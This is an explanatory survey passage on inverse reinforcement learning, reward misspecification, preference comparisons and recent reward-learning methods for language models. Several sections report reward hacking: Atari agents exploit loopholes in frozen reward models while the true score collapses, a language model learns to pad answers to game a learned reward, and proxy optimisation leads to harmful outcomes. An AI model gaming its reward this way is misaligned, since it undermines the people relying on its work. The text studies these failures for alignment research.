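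A slightly wrong discount factor can do much more damage. In the world with states A and B, a person with a discount factor of 0.91 gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in B, so they go to B and stay there. The observer assumes a factor of 0.90 and so can't detect potential-based shaping that uses 0.90. If the potential is 0 at A and 1,000 at B, the shaped reward is 0 for staying in A, 900 for moving to B, −99 for staying in B and −999 for moving back.

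| Plan | Value with a factor of 0.90 | Value with a factor of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Start in A and stay | 0 | 0 |
| Start in A, move to B and stay | 9 | −101 |
| Start in B and stay | −990 | −1,100 |
| Start in B, move to A and stay | −999 | −999 |

This reward explains the person's behaviour perfectly with the observer's factor, but with the person's own factor the best policy is to leave B and stay in A, which is the opposite of what the person does.

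Skalse and Abate prove that no method of this kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error in the discount factor, however small. They prove the same for errors about where actions lead. Smaller errors need larger shaping terms to produce a distance this large, so an observer could avoid the reward in the table by preferring rewards with small numbers. But that helps only if the person's true reward is small too, and the earlier paper reports that such restrictions make little difference to its results. The problem matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

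They also show that, under Boltzmann rationality, a tiny error in the choice probabilities can almost reverse the inferred ranking. For example, if a person picks one of two options 50.1% of the time but the observer puts the figure at 49.9%, the observer infers the opposite preference. The person may be nearly indifferent and hardly mind, or they may care a great deal but choose erratically. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against such reversals, but it doesn't show that typical errors are large.

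Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They too constructed a small bias that ruins the inference, but it had to affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. Under an extra condition, they prove that

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

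The divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. But in their simulations of short-sighted and overconfident people, the errors behaved as the bound predicts.

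They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the combined recordings and had an observer infer the pad's position from the policy's play. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as they changed the observer's model of the player from a nearly perfect one to the imitation policy.

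This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and Hong and colleagues assumed that a correct human model would identify it. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption usually fails. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because a very small reward is close to its own negative. The two sets of results are compatible, since a roughly correct human model may well be enough when engineers have reduced the reward to a few numbers, as they had in most of the robotics projects.

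In simulations with several biases, *Human irrationality* reports that treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

If the observer models a bias correctly, the bias can even make the reward easier to infer, as it did with the optimist near the hole. In a simulated merging task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so the observer learned about as much as it would from ruling out two of the four rewards.

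### Principle and accuracy

Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), brings several of these results together. Skalse argues that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate human model gives a mostly accurate reward, but perhaps insurmountable if a slight error in the model can ruin the result. The proofs establish that a slight error can ruin it, while the experiments suggest that in small tasks it often doesn't. No one knows how often it would for something as complicated as a person's values.

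The theoretical obstacle is real but probably narrower than the theorem suggests. Someone has to supply normative assumptions, but hardly anyone would dispute the ones needed to rule out the explanation that a driver always tries to do badly. People do disagree about whether behaviour like Bob's is a mistake, and recording more of it won't settle that disagreement.

For most everyday choices, the larger obstacle seems to be modelling people accurately. An observer has to know what a person believes, how far ahead they plan and how they weigh the future. Researchers can study each of these separately, and better models should improve the inferred rewards. Inference is hardest for the decisions where people most want a machine to outperform them, because their own behaviour is least reliable there and errors in the inferred reward are hardest to notice.

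## Engineering assumptions that do not hold for human values

Even a good model of human error would not show that IRL can learn what people value. The main reason to expect that it can is an analogy with robotics, which runs roughly like this:

1. IRL taught robots tasks whose rewards nobody could write down.
2. Nobody can write down human values either.
3. IRL, given enough data and computing power, can therefore teach a machine human values.

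The first premise is mostly true, at least of LittleDog and Crusher. The engineers could easily list the features that needed weights, such as the slope of the ground or the density of the bushes, but they could not write down the weights themselves.

The second premise is true in a different sense. Nobody has a complete list of what people value, and some of the things that belong on it, such as dignity and friendship, are hard to define, let alone measure. A method that finds weights for a list does not supply the list. The conclusion therefore also needs the premise that the conditions which made IRL work for robots hold for values, or that something can replace them.

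### What the engineers could assume

| Assumption | In the engineering work | For a person's values |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can list the features | LittleDog's engineers chose slope, roughness and similar measurements | Any list is incomplete, and many entries are hard to measure |
| The dynamics are known or measurable | Each move in the taxi model leads to one known road segment | Nobody can reliably predict how a new law or technology will change people's lives |
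| There is one bounded task | Crusher had to reach the next waypoint | Values affect everything a person does, and they conflict |
| The demonstrator is good at the task | An expert pilot flew the helicopter | People are often bad at getting what they want, and nobody has practised the largest decisions |
| People can watch the result and reject it | Abbeel and Ng looked at the learned driving policies and picked one | Some results take decades to appear or cannot be undone |
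| The reward stays the same | A good foothold remains a good foothold | People change their minds, sometimes because of the machine |
| One reward describes everyone involved | 25 taxi drivers shared one set of weights | People disagree, and an average may suit nobody |

The missing list of features matters most, because more data of the same kind does not make up for it. Abbeel and Ng note that a designer can avoid choosing features by giving every combination of state and action its own, which allows any reward function. But a demonstration in one state then reveals nothing directly about the reward in another, and the number of demonstrations their guarantee requires grows slightly faster than the number of features. Neural networks partly solve this because they can learn useful combinations of measurements, but they still need a description of each state that contains the relevant information.

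The engineers could also reject a bad result, which protected them when any of the other assumptions failed. When the helicopter's controls oscillated, the researchers saw it and raised a penalty, so they did not need to have predicted the problem. A person can reject a machine's dinner suggestion in the same way, but may not notice for thirty years that a pension plan is bad.

The third assumption is that the reward is fixed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that most alignment methods treat preferences as unchanging and as independent of other people and social norms. They think this is reasonable for short interactions that can be separated from their social context. It is not reasonable over a lifetime, because a machine that combined someone's choices at 25 and 60 might infer a reward that the person never had.

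### From matching to optimising

A robot can behave well with the wrong reward if it only has to match its demonstrator in familiar conditions. The same reward can do great harm when a more capable machine searches for the plan that maximizes it under any conditions.

Suppose a machine learns to schedule delivery vans from the records of a dispatcher who works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. It correctly infers a reward of 1 for each parcel and −0.5 for each litre of fuel. The dispatcher would also subtract 3 for every household that a van woke at night, but the vans have never run at night. If noise is not one of the machine's features, the inferred reward has no weight for it. If noise is a feature but the machine's model covers only the working day, every weight on noise fits the records equally well, and the usual preference for small weights sets it to zero.

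The machine then gets permission to run the vans at any hour.

| Schedule | Parcels | Fuel (litres) | Households woken | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher's | 100 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Best in working hours | 110 | 40 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Best at any hour | 200 | 60 | 90 | 170 | −100 |

The weight on noise is equally wrong in all three rows, but the error matters only in the last. Because the machine ignores noise, it also will not give up anything to reduce it. If driving slowly past the houses would wake nobody and use one extra litre of fuel, the machine would still drive fast, to save 0.5.

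In this case the neighbours would complain and the company would add a term for noise, but some omissions are harder to notice.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives familiar examples of the same pattern, such as measuring education by test scores and health by step counts. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves under five assumptions that an optimised agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out, whichever alignment method its developers use.

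A learned reward can be wrong about only one outcome and still lead to disaster. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a learned value function catastrophic if pursuing it ever more strongly drives human value to its lowest possible level. Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them (depending on which), and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. The machine's value function is the same except that it assigns 1 to the crash, so pursuing it ever more strongly leads to the crash.

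In one of their models of optimisation, the probability of an outcome is proportional to its starting probability times exp(k × the machine's value for that outcome), where k measures the machine's power. The results below assume that the four outcomes start out equally likely.

| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
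| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a machine that has the wrong value for a single outcome can cause a catastrophe. Twenty on/off switches have about a million possible outcomes, so a machine could agree with people about the value of 99.9999% of them and still cause the worst one.

A complete list of features does not remove the problem either. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which leaving out any one thing people care about always ends in catastrophe. Cross and colleagues studied machines whose objectives include everything people care about but may trade those things off differently than people would. In their example, a restaurant's machine is designed to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. Some weightings lead it to serve as many meals as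 possible and give up satisfaction entirely. The machine still takes every opportunity to improve one without harming the other, so the damage depends on how bad the most lopsided efficient outcome is.

These proofs show that harmful value functions exist, but Cross and colleagues say they do not show how likely training is to produce one. A function that is right everywhere except for a peak at the worst outcome is contrived, and they expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) presents a more pessimistic view, that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The van example suggests a reason for concern even without a contrived error, because the data lacks exactly the schedules that the dispatcher could not use, and some of those score best on the learned reward.

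There is also some evidence from trained systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a critique from November 2026, cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward first raised and then lowered performance on the standard the reward was meant to approximate.

IRL is particularly prone to mistaking means for ends, because behaviour often does not show which is which. Suppose someone saves up for a trip worth 100 to them and values the savings only as a way to pay for it. Each trip uses up the savings, so they can go only once every 25 months. A machine that wrongly assigns a reward of 5 to each month with full savings will never book the trip, because keeping the money earns 5 a month and travelling earns an average of 4. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example with this structure and proves that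 even slight confusion of means and ends can cause severe misalignment.

One response is to optimise less. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilizers, which choose from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best. If the actions come from what human dispatchers normally do, they will rarely include night deliveries. But the machine also passes over unusual plans that are better.

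### Missing features, options and concepts

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested what happens when a person cares about something a robot has no feature for (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020). Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features included the distances to the table and the laptop, but not the distance to the person.

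Their method can estimate the Boltzmann parameter α together with the reward weights because it fixes the overall size of the weights. If α is low for every set of weights, none of the robot's features explains the movement well. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot reached a confident and correct answer from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation.

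The researchers then changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person now happened to avoid the laptop too, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Its confidence was lower when it used all twelve together, because other people's paths passed close to the laptop.

In a second study, 12 new participants corrected the arm while it moved. A standard learner treated every push as evidence about the features it had, so someone who straightened a tilted cup might also change how high the robot carried it. A learner that gave less weight to pushes its features could not explain performed significantly better when the right feature was missing, and equally well when it was present.

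This is useful for a robot with three features, but Bobu and colleagues warn that it gets harder as the range of possible rewards grows, because some reward will fit almost any small set of demonstrations. In value learning, a short list of features will probably omit something important, but the machine has a fair chance of detecting the omission. With a very flexible model, an omission is less likely, but the machine is also much less likely to detect it. Their method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

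A machine can have the right features and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

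Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grids, with randomly chosen options for the person and the robot. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Best option is on | Robot's list, compared with the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | Shorter | 0.04 |
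| Both lists | Longer | −0.04 |
| Both lists | Partly different | −0.001 |
| The robot's list only | Longer | 0.228 |
| The robot's list only | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The first two rows cancel out because swapping the two lists turns one kind of mistake into the other. The last row is bad because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a tenant can afford only two flats, one damp and one damper, and takes the first. A robot whose list includes this flat and ten dry ones, but not the damper one, would infer that the tenant likes damp. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes this case less likely. But their lists were random, and real people's options are limited systematically, for instance by money.

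People may also use different concepts from the machine. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a person standing in a bike lane without realizing it is one. An observer who assumes the person recognizes the bike lane might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

The proposed solution is to infer the reward together with T̃, the person's simplified picture of how actions work, much as the food-truck researchers inferred tastes together with beliefs. Standard IRL uses the true dynamics T instead. Rane and colleagues show that the resulting loss in value is at most γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between T and T̃. With γ at 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a difference of only 0.1, this bound is 9, while no policy can be worth more than 10. The actual loss may be smaller, but the bound allows a very large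 one.

In their test, a walker prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. On two of three maps, the only way to the bakery is through a building that the walker doesn't realise is unlocked, so the walker goes to the restaurant twice and the bakery once. Standard IRL confidently inferred that the walker preferred the restaurant, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for the bakery.

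One hundred people judged the same walks. At least 98% identified the preferred destination in the three easier cases, and 70% did so in this one. That is well above chance, but the instructions had told participants that some walkers overlook the openings, and the researchers asked about this directly. The joint method's answers correlated with people's at 0.970, compared with 0.757 for standard IRL, though each correlation was based on only four cases.

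The joint method worked because its designers knew which concept the walker might lack. Rane and colleagues accept that real situations contain countless possible concepts. They give the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A machine could choose this explanation over lack of interest only if its hypotheses included it.

### Whether choices reveal values

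All these repairs assume that a correct reward function exists and that the difficulty is finding it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this. They argue that a preference is only a ranking of one option above another, and that people construct these rankings from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty or health. For example, two people may choose the same job, one for the money and the other to be near a sick parent. If the parent recovers, their choices may diverge, and a machine that has learned only their rankings can't predict when this will happen.

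They also argue that some values have no common scale. In their example, a person must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If the options were equal, a slightly higher wage in one country should make the person prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function has to rank the options or call them equal, so it cannot represent this attitude.

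A defender of IRL can reply that values could be the features, making the reward a weighted sum of honesty, health and so on. The reward would then contain a person's reasons as well as their rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this attractive but incomplete, because it still puts everything on one scale and because a sensor cannot measure a concept such as helpfulness. To judge whether an act was helpful, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act advanced it.

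Another reply is that economists already correct preferences for mistakes, for example by ignoring choices influenced by addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) answers that every such correction relies on ideas about which choices should count, and that these ideas come from outside the theory of preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong identified the same need for normative assumptions.

The best defence is the more modest claim that a reward function can be a good summary of what someone wants in a particular setting without being a theory of value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people buying groceries or planning a journey usually weigh quality against price, or time against comfort, and that learning a reward is reasonable there. Robotics fits this description well. Their objection applies to a machine that acts for someone across their whole life, where it would face conflicts the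 person has never resolved.

They also keep a role for inference from behaviour. In their model, people evaluate the options by several separate standards, combine the results where they can, and then decide. An observer could try to work backwards through these stages, which would extend IRL. They suggest taking the meanings of words like "helpful" from language models, which have learned roughly how people use them, because decisions alone probably contain too little information. This is a promising way to fill in the missing list of features, although knowing what a word means does not show how much a given person cares about what it describes.

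Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning general-purpose assistants with standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people affected, rather than with an individual's preferences. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, objects to using even coherent, widely shared preferences as the target, arguing that they often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let systems adapt to different people only above that minimum. Both proposals move the hard decisions from the learning algorithm to whoever sets the standards. This is more transparent than hiding those decisions in a choice of features, but people who disagree about values will also disagree about the standards.

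Researchers have been slow to take up these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. The 82% figure is partly a result of how the papers were chosen, because each had to cite at least one of four well-known works on alignment, most of which are about learning from human preferences. The review also reports that 53% of the papers treated values as unchanging, but the people who classified the papers agreed on that question only about half the time.

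## Why preference comparisons replaced demonstrations

Most developers who now teach an AI system a reward have people compare pieces of its behaviour rather than demonstrate the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set the pattern for this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a method for tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot perform, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human's.

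### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network called the reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If r₁ and r₂ are the totals for the two clips, the method assumes that

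P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose the reward model gives one attempt at a backflip a total of 1.5 and another a total of 0.5. It predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. If the person picks the second, training lowers the first total and raises the second, both in proportion to the probability the model gave to the attempt the person rejected. With a step size of 1, each total moves by 0.73, to 0.77 and 1.23, and the predicted chance for the first attempt falls to 39%. If the person had picked the first, each total would have moved by only 0.27, and the predicted chance would have risen to 82%.

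Under this formula, a person picks a clip worth 10 less than the other only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so one accidental answer could badly distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which means that people get even the most obvious comparison wrong 5% of the time.

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it using the predicted rewards.
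2. The program selects pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it with less than an hour of training and 900 comparisons, which the researchers answered themselves. On eight standard robotics tasks in simulation, 700 human answers per task gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers per game, the system improved substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

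### Judging what one cannot perform

The backflip is good evidence that people can judge behaviour they could not demonstrate. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed more generally that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, a machine trained on human judgements can become better than its teachers, rather than only matching them as a perfect imitator would.

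Comparisons extend what people can teach, but only where someone can tell good results from bad ones. Leike and colleagues note that a person may be unable to evaluate machine code, a folded protein, or the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem, which take time to appear. They propose training simpler assistants to help with the evaluation. For a system that writes novels, for instance, one assistant might summarise the plot and another might check the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one round to the next. Many decisions about values also have results that people cannot judge well enough to compare.

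### Cheaper questions, and better-chosen ones

Comparisons are quick and cheap to collect. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair and needed no skill at the task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. However, each answer carries little information, at most one bit, so a person who answers every four seconds provides at most 900 bits an hour.

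Choosing the pairs for which the predicted answer is least certain can partly make up for this. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The timing of the comparisons mattered more. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people correct such behaviour when it appears. DAgger similarly lets demonstrators correct a system during training, but they have to know the right action.

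### No planning inside the inference

A demonstration is evidence about the reward only in relation to what else the person could have done. In maximum-entropy IRL, the formula for a path's probability therefore has a sum over all possible paths in its denominator. Atari games allow up to 18 actions per step, so 25 steps of play can have about 2 × 10³¹ possible action sequences. That is too many to add up directly, so the program has to approximate the sum by planning or sampling under each candidate reward. When a person compares two options instead, the denominator has only one term for each option, and the program can compute it exactly.

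The system still has to learn a policy, but it does so separately from fitting the reward model. This is an advantage because planning errors, the main obstacle for Shah and Gundotra's team, no longer directly distort the inferred reward.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that the best IRL methods of the time failed on Atari games even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Preference comparisons had worked on many of the same games, although this doesn't show that planning caused the difference.

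### Two complaints about IRL

Leike and colleagues also objected that, in IRL as it stood, behaviour does not determine the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere always fits. Comparisons exclude the zero reward, because under that reward people would choose each clip in a pair half the time. But demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person exclude it too, so in this respect comparisons improve on Ng and Russell's formulation more than on later IRL.

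A better argument for comparisons is that they can cover situations that a competent demonstrator avoids. In the world with states A, B and C, an agent that never enters C does not reveal how bad C is, but a person can compare a clip of C with a clip of B. Even so, people would reject C almost every time whether it was worth 10 less than B or 1,000 less, so their choices between the two clips would hardly distinguish bad from catastrophic. Comparisons are also behaviour, so Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that they cannot reveal by themselves which of a person's judgements are mistakes.

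The other complaint was that standard IRL requires people to demonstrate wishes they could simply state. Asking for coffee at 8 a.m. every day is much easier than making it at 8 a.m. for several days while a robot watches. This is a fair criticism of demonstrations, but comparing clips of different mornings would not be much better, so the complaint is an argument for using language, which Leike and colleagues also recommended.

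### Using both on Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether demonstrations and preference comparisons work better together. An expert game tester had recorded several episodes of each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate this play, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons. It never saw the score. In most runs, a program answered the comparisons according to the true score, which let the researchers try many settings. In others, human contractors answered them.

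Agents trained on demonstrations and only about 1,000 preference comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. They also exceeded human performance at Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not have done. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

Demonstrations helped most in games where random exploration rarely finds anything useful. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress, because the person saw only clips of aimless play. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation made the results much worse unless the program also used the demonstrations as examples of preferred clips.

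Human answers usually worked about as well as the simulated ones, but they did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors often tried to encourage promising behaviour, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the system repeated the same fruitless moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised dying, which the game's score does not. Their judgements and the score measured different things, but that doesn't make the judgements wrong, since a person might reasonably dislike dying in a game.

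The researchers also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new systems on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new systems exploited loopholes in the reward models, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting failures of this kind when new comparisons kept coming in during training, because the annotator could judge clips that showed a loophole as worse.

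### The same model of human error

Comparisons look quite unlike demonstrations, but the assumption behind them is nearly the same. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices by a Boltzmann-rational person:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour that the choice stands for)

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses, as α did earlier. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the behaviour each option stands for.

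| What the person does | Assumed options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Uses an off switch | Press it or do nothing | The robot stays where it is or carries on |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |
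| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |

A choice from more options can be stronger evidence. Suppose one candidate reward gives the chosen path 2 and every other path 0, and another gives every path 0. If β is 1, choosing that path over a single alternative multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by 1.8. Choosing it over 999 alternatives multiplies them by 7.3. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, a robot that could choose which kind of feedback to request learned most from demonstrations at first and from comparisons later, when it was refining its estimate of the reward.

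Comparisons do remove one source of error, uncertainty about which options the person had, because the program supplies both of them. That uncertainty misled the robot about the shopper and the peanuts.

Preference comparisons still assume that errors are random. The allowance for 10% random answers covers slips, but not a mistake someone makes every time. A driver who wrongly believes the ring road is closed would prefer a clip of the left turn in every comparison, and the reward model would learn that left turns are good. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

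The switch to preference comparisons mostly removed the machine's uncertainty about its objective. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. But the robot in an assistance game takes its uncertainty into account when it decides whether to act or ask. Their policy maximised the average of three reward models, and disagreements between the models affected only the choice of clips. If the models scored an act at 4, 4 and −5, the policy would choose it over doing nothing, because the average is 1, and would have no incentive to ask anyone about the −5.

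Leike and colleagues wanted to restore some of this caution by having the machine defer to a person, or avoid risks, when its reward model's predictions were uncertain. They thought the neural networks of 2018 could not estimate this uncertainty well enough for the approach to work reliably in unfamiliar situations.

### Demonstrations in language models

Developers still use demonstrations. They commonly start tuning a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good example answers one token at a time, and use comparisons afterwards. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *InverseRLignment* that supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning. It therefore has cloning's usual weakness, that small errors lead to larger ones.

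Sun and van der Schaar returned to IRL to get more out of the demonstrations. They say preference data is noisy, expensive to collect and hard to gather when the text is private, whereas hospitals and customer-service departments already have records of experts at work. Their 2025 review stresses that language also suits IRL because its transitions are known exactly. That is true only of the text, not of what happens when someone acts on the answer.

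The obvious method is to train a classifier to distinguish expert answers from the model's own and use its output as the reward, much as adversarial imitation does. Sun and van der Schaar found that if an expert or a stronger model wrote the examples, the classifier may learn to recognise the writer's phrasing instead of the quality of the answers. They therefore trained the classifier to distinguish the model's answers after fine-tuning from its answers before fine-tuning. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so differences of style matter less.

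They used this reward to pick the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, then asked GPT-4 to compare the result with a plain fine-tuned answer. On a test of helpfulness, the selected answer won 93% of the time. Against answers selected by a reward model trained on preference data, it won 32% of the comparisons and lost 38%, and on a test of harmlessness it won 42% and lost 23%. The two kinds of reward model were about equally good by this measure. But GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, and its developers had tuned it with RLHF, so human preferences had probably already influenced them.

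Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead changed the fine-tuning objective itself. For each token a that follows text s and produces text s′, their program minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ(v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s′))²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and it is the only term left when λ is 0. The expression in brackets has the same form as Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward that explains a choice, so the second term favours explanations with small rewards. The second term also links each token to the value of the text that follows, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

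On models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, the method made answers slightly better, most clearly on mathematics problems, and more varied. Variety is useful because later training on preferences needs answers that differ enough to compare. The method doesn't need new text from the model during training, so it takes much less computation than adversarial imitation.

### PARED and other recent work

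*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) introduced PARED, the most direct descendant of the older methods. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it starts from a short list of features that its designers chose. The eight features cover an answer's helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length, and another language model scores the first two out of 10. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers using only these features, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration.

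They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. A different language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. The win rates exclude ties.

| Training | Adults | Children | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
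| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Here, it treated each demonstration as the better answer and one of the model's own answers as the worse one. The table therefore compares two ways of using demonstrations, and doesn't show how well PARED would do compared with training on real human preferences. The result varies by model. On a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, PARED raised the combined win rate from 50.1% after fine-tuning to 61.8%, but using the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly raised it to 75.9%.

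PARED had the same problem as the frozen reward models on Atari. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating the classifier, the model learned to write long answers, which scored well. Average length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers kept the average near 648 tokens. Because the reward had so few features, the researchers could see from its weights that length was the problem. Such problems are much harder to see in a large neural reward model.

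Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote these demonstrations, not people. The reward reflects how GPT-5.1's answers differ from a smaller model's. Wiliński and colleagues call the method classical adversarial imitation learning applied to language models.

Other recent work they describe has similar aims. One 2026 method combines a classifier of this kind with rewards for answers that a program can check, and another matches the internal features of a language model. A method from late 2025 trains a model and a critic together on expert answers to reasoning problems. *rePIRL*, also from 2026, infers rewards for steps of reasoning. All of these methods are designed to produce better answers or closer imitation, not to learn what people value. PARED comes closest because it learns separate weights for adults and children, but those weights reflect how GPT-5.1 writes when told to address a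 child, not what children or their parents want.
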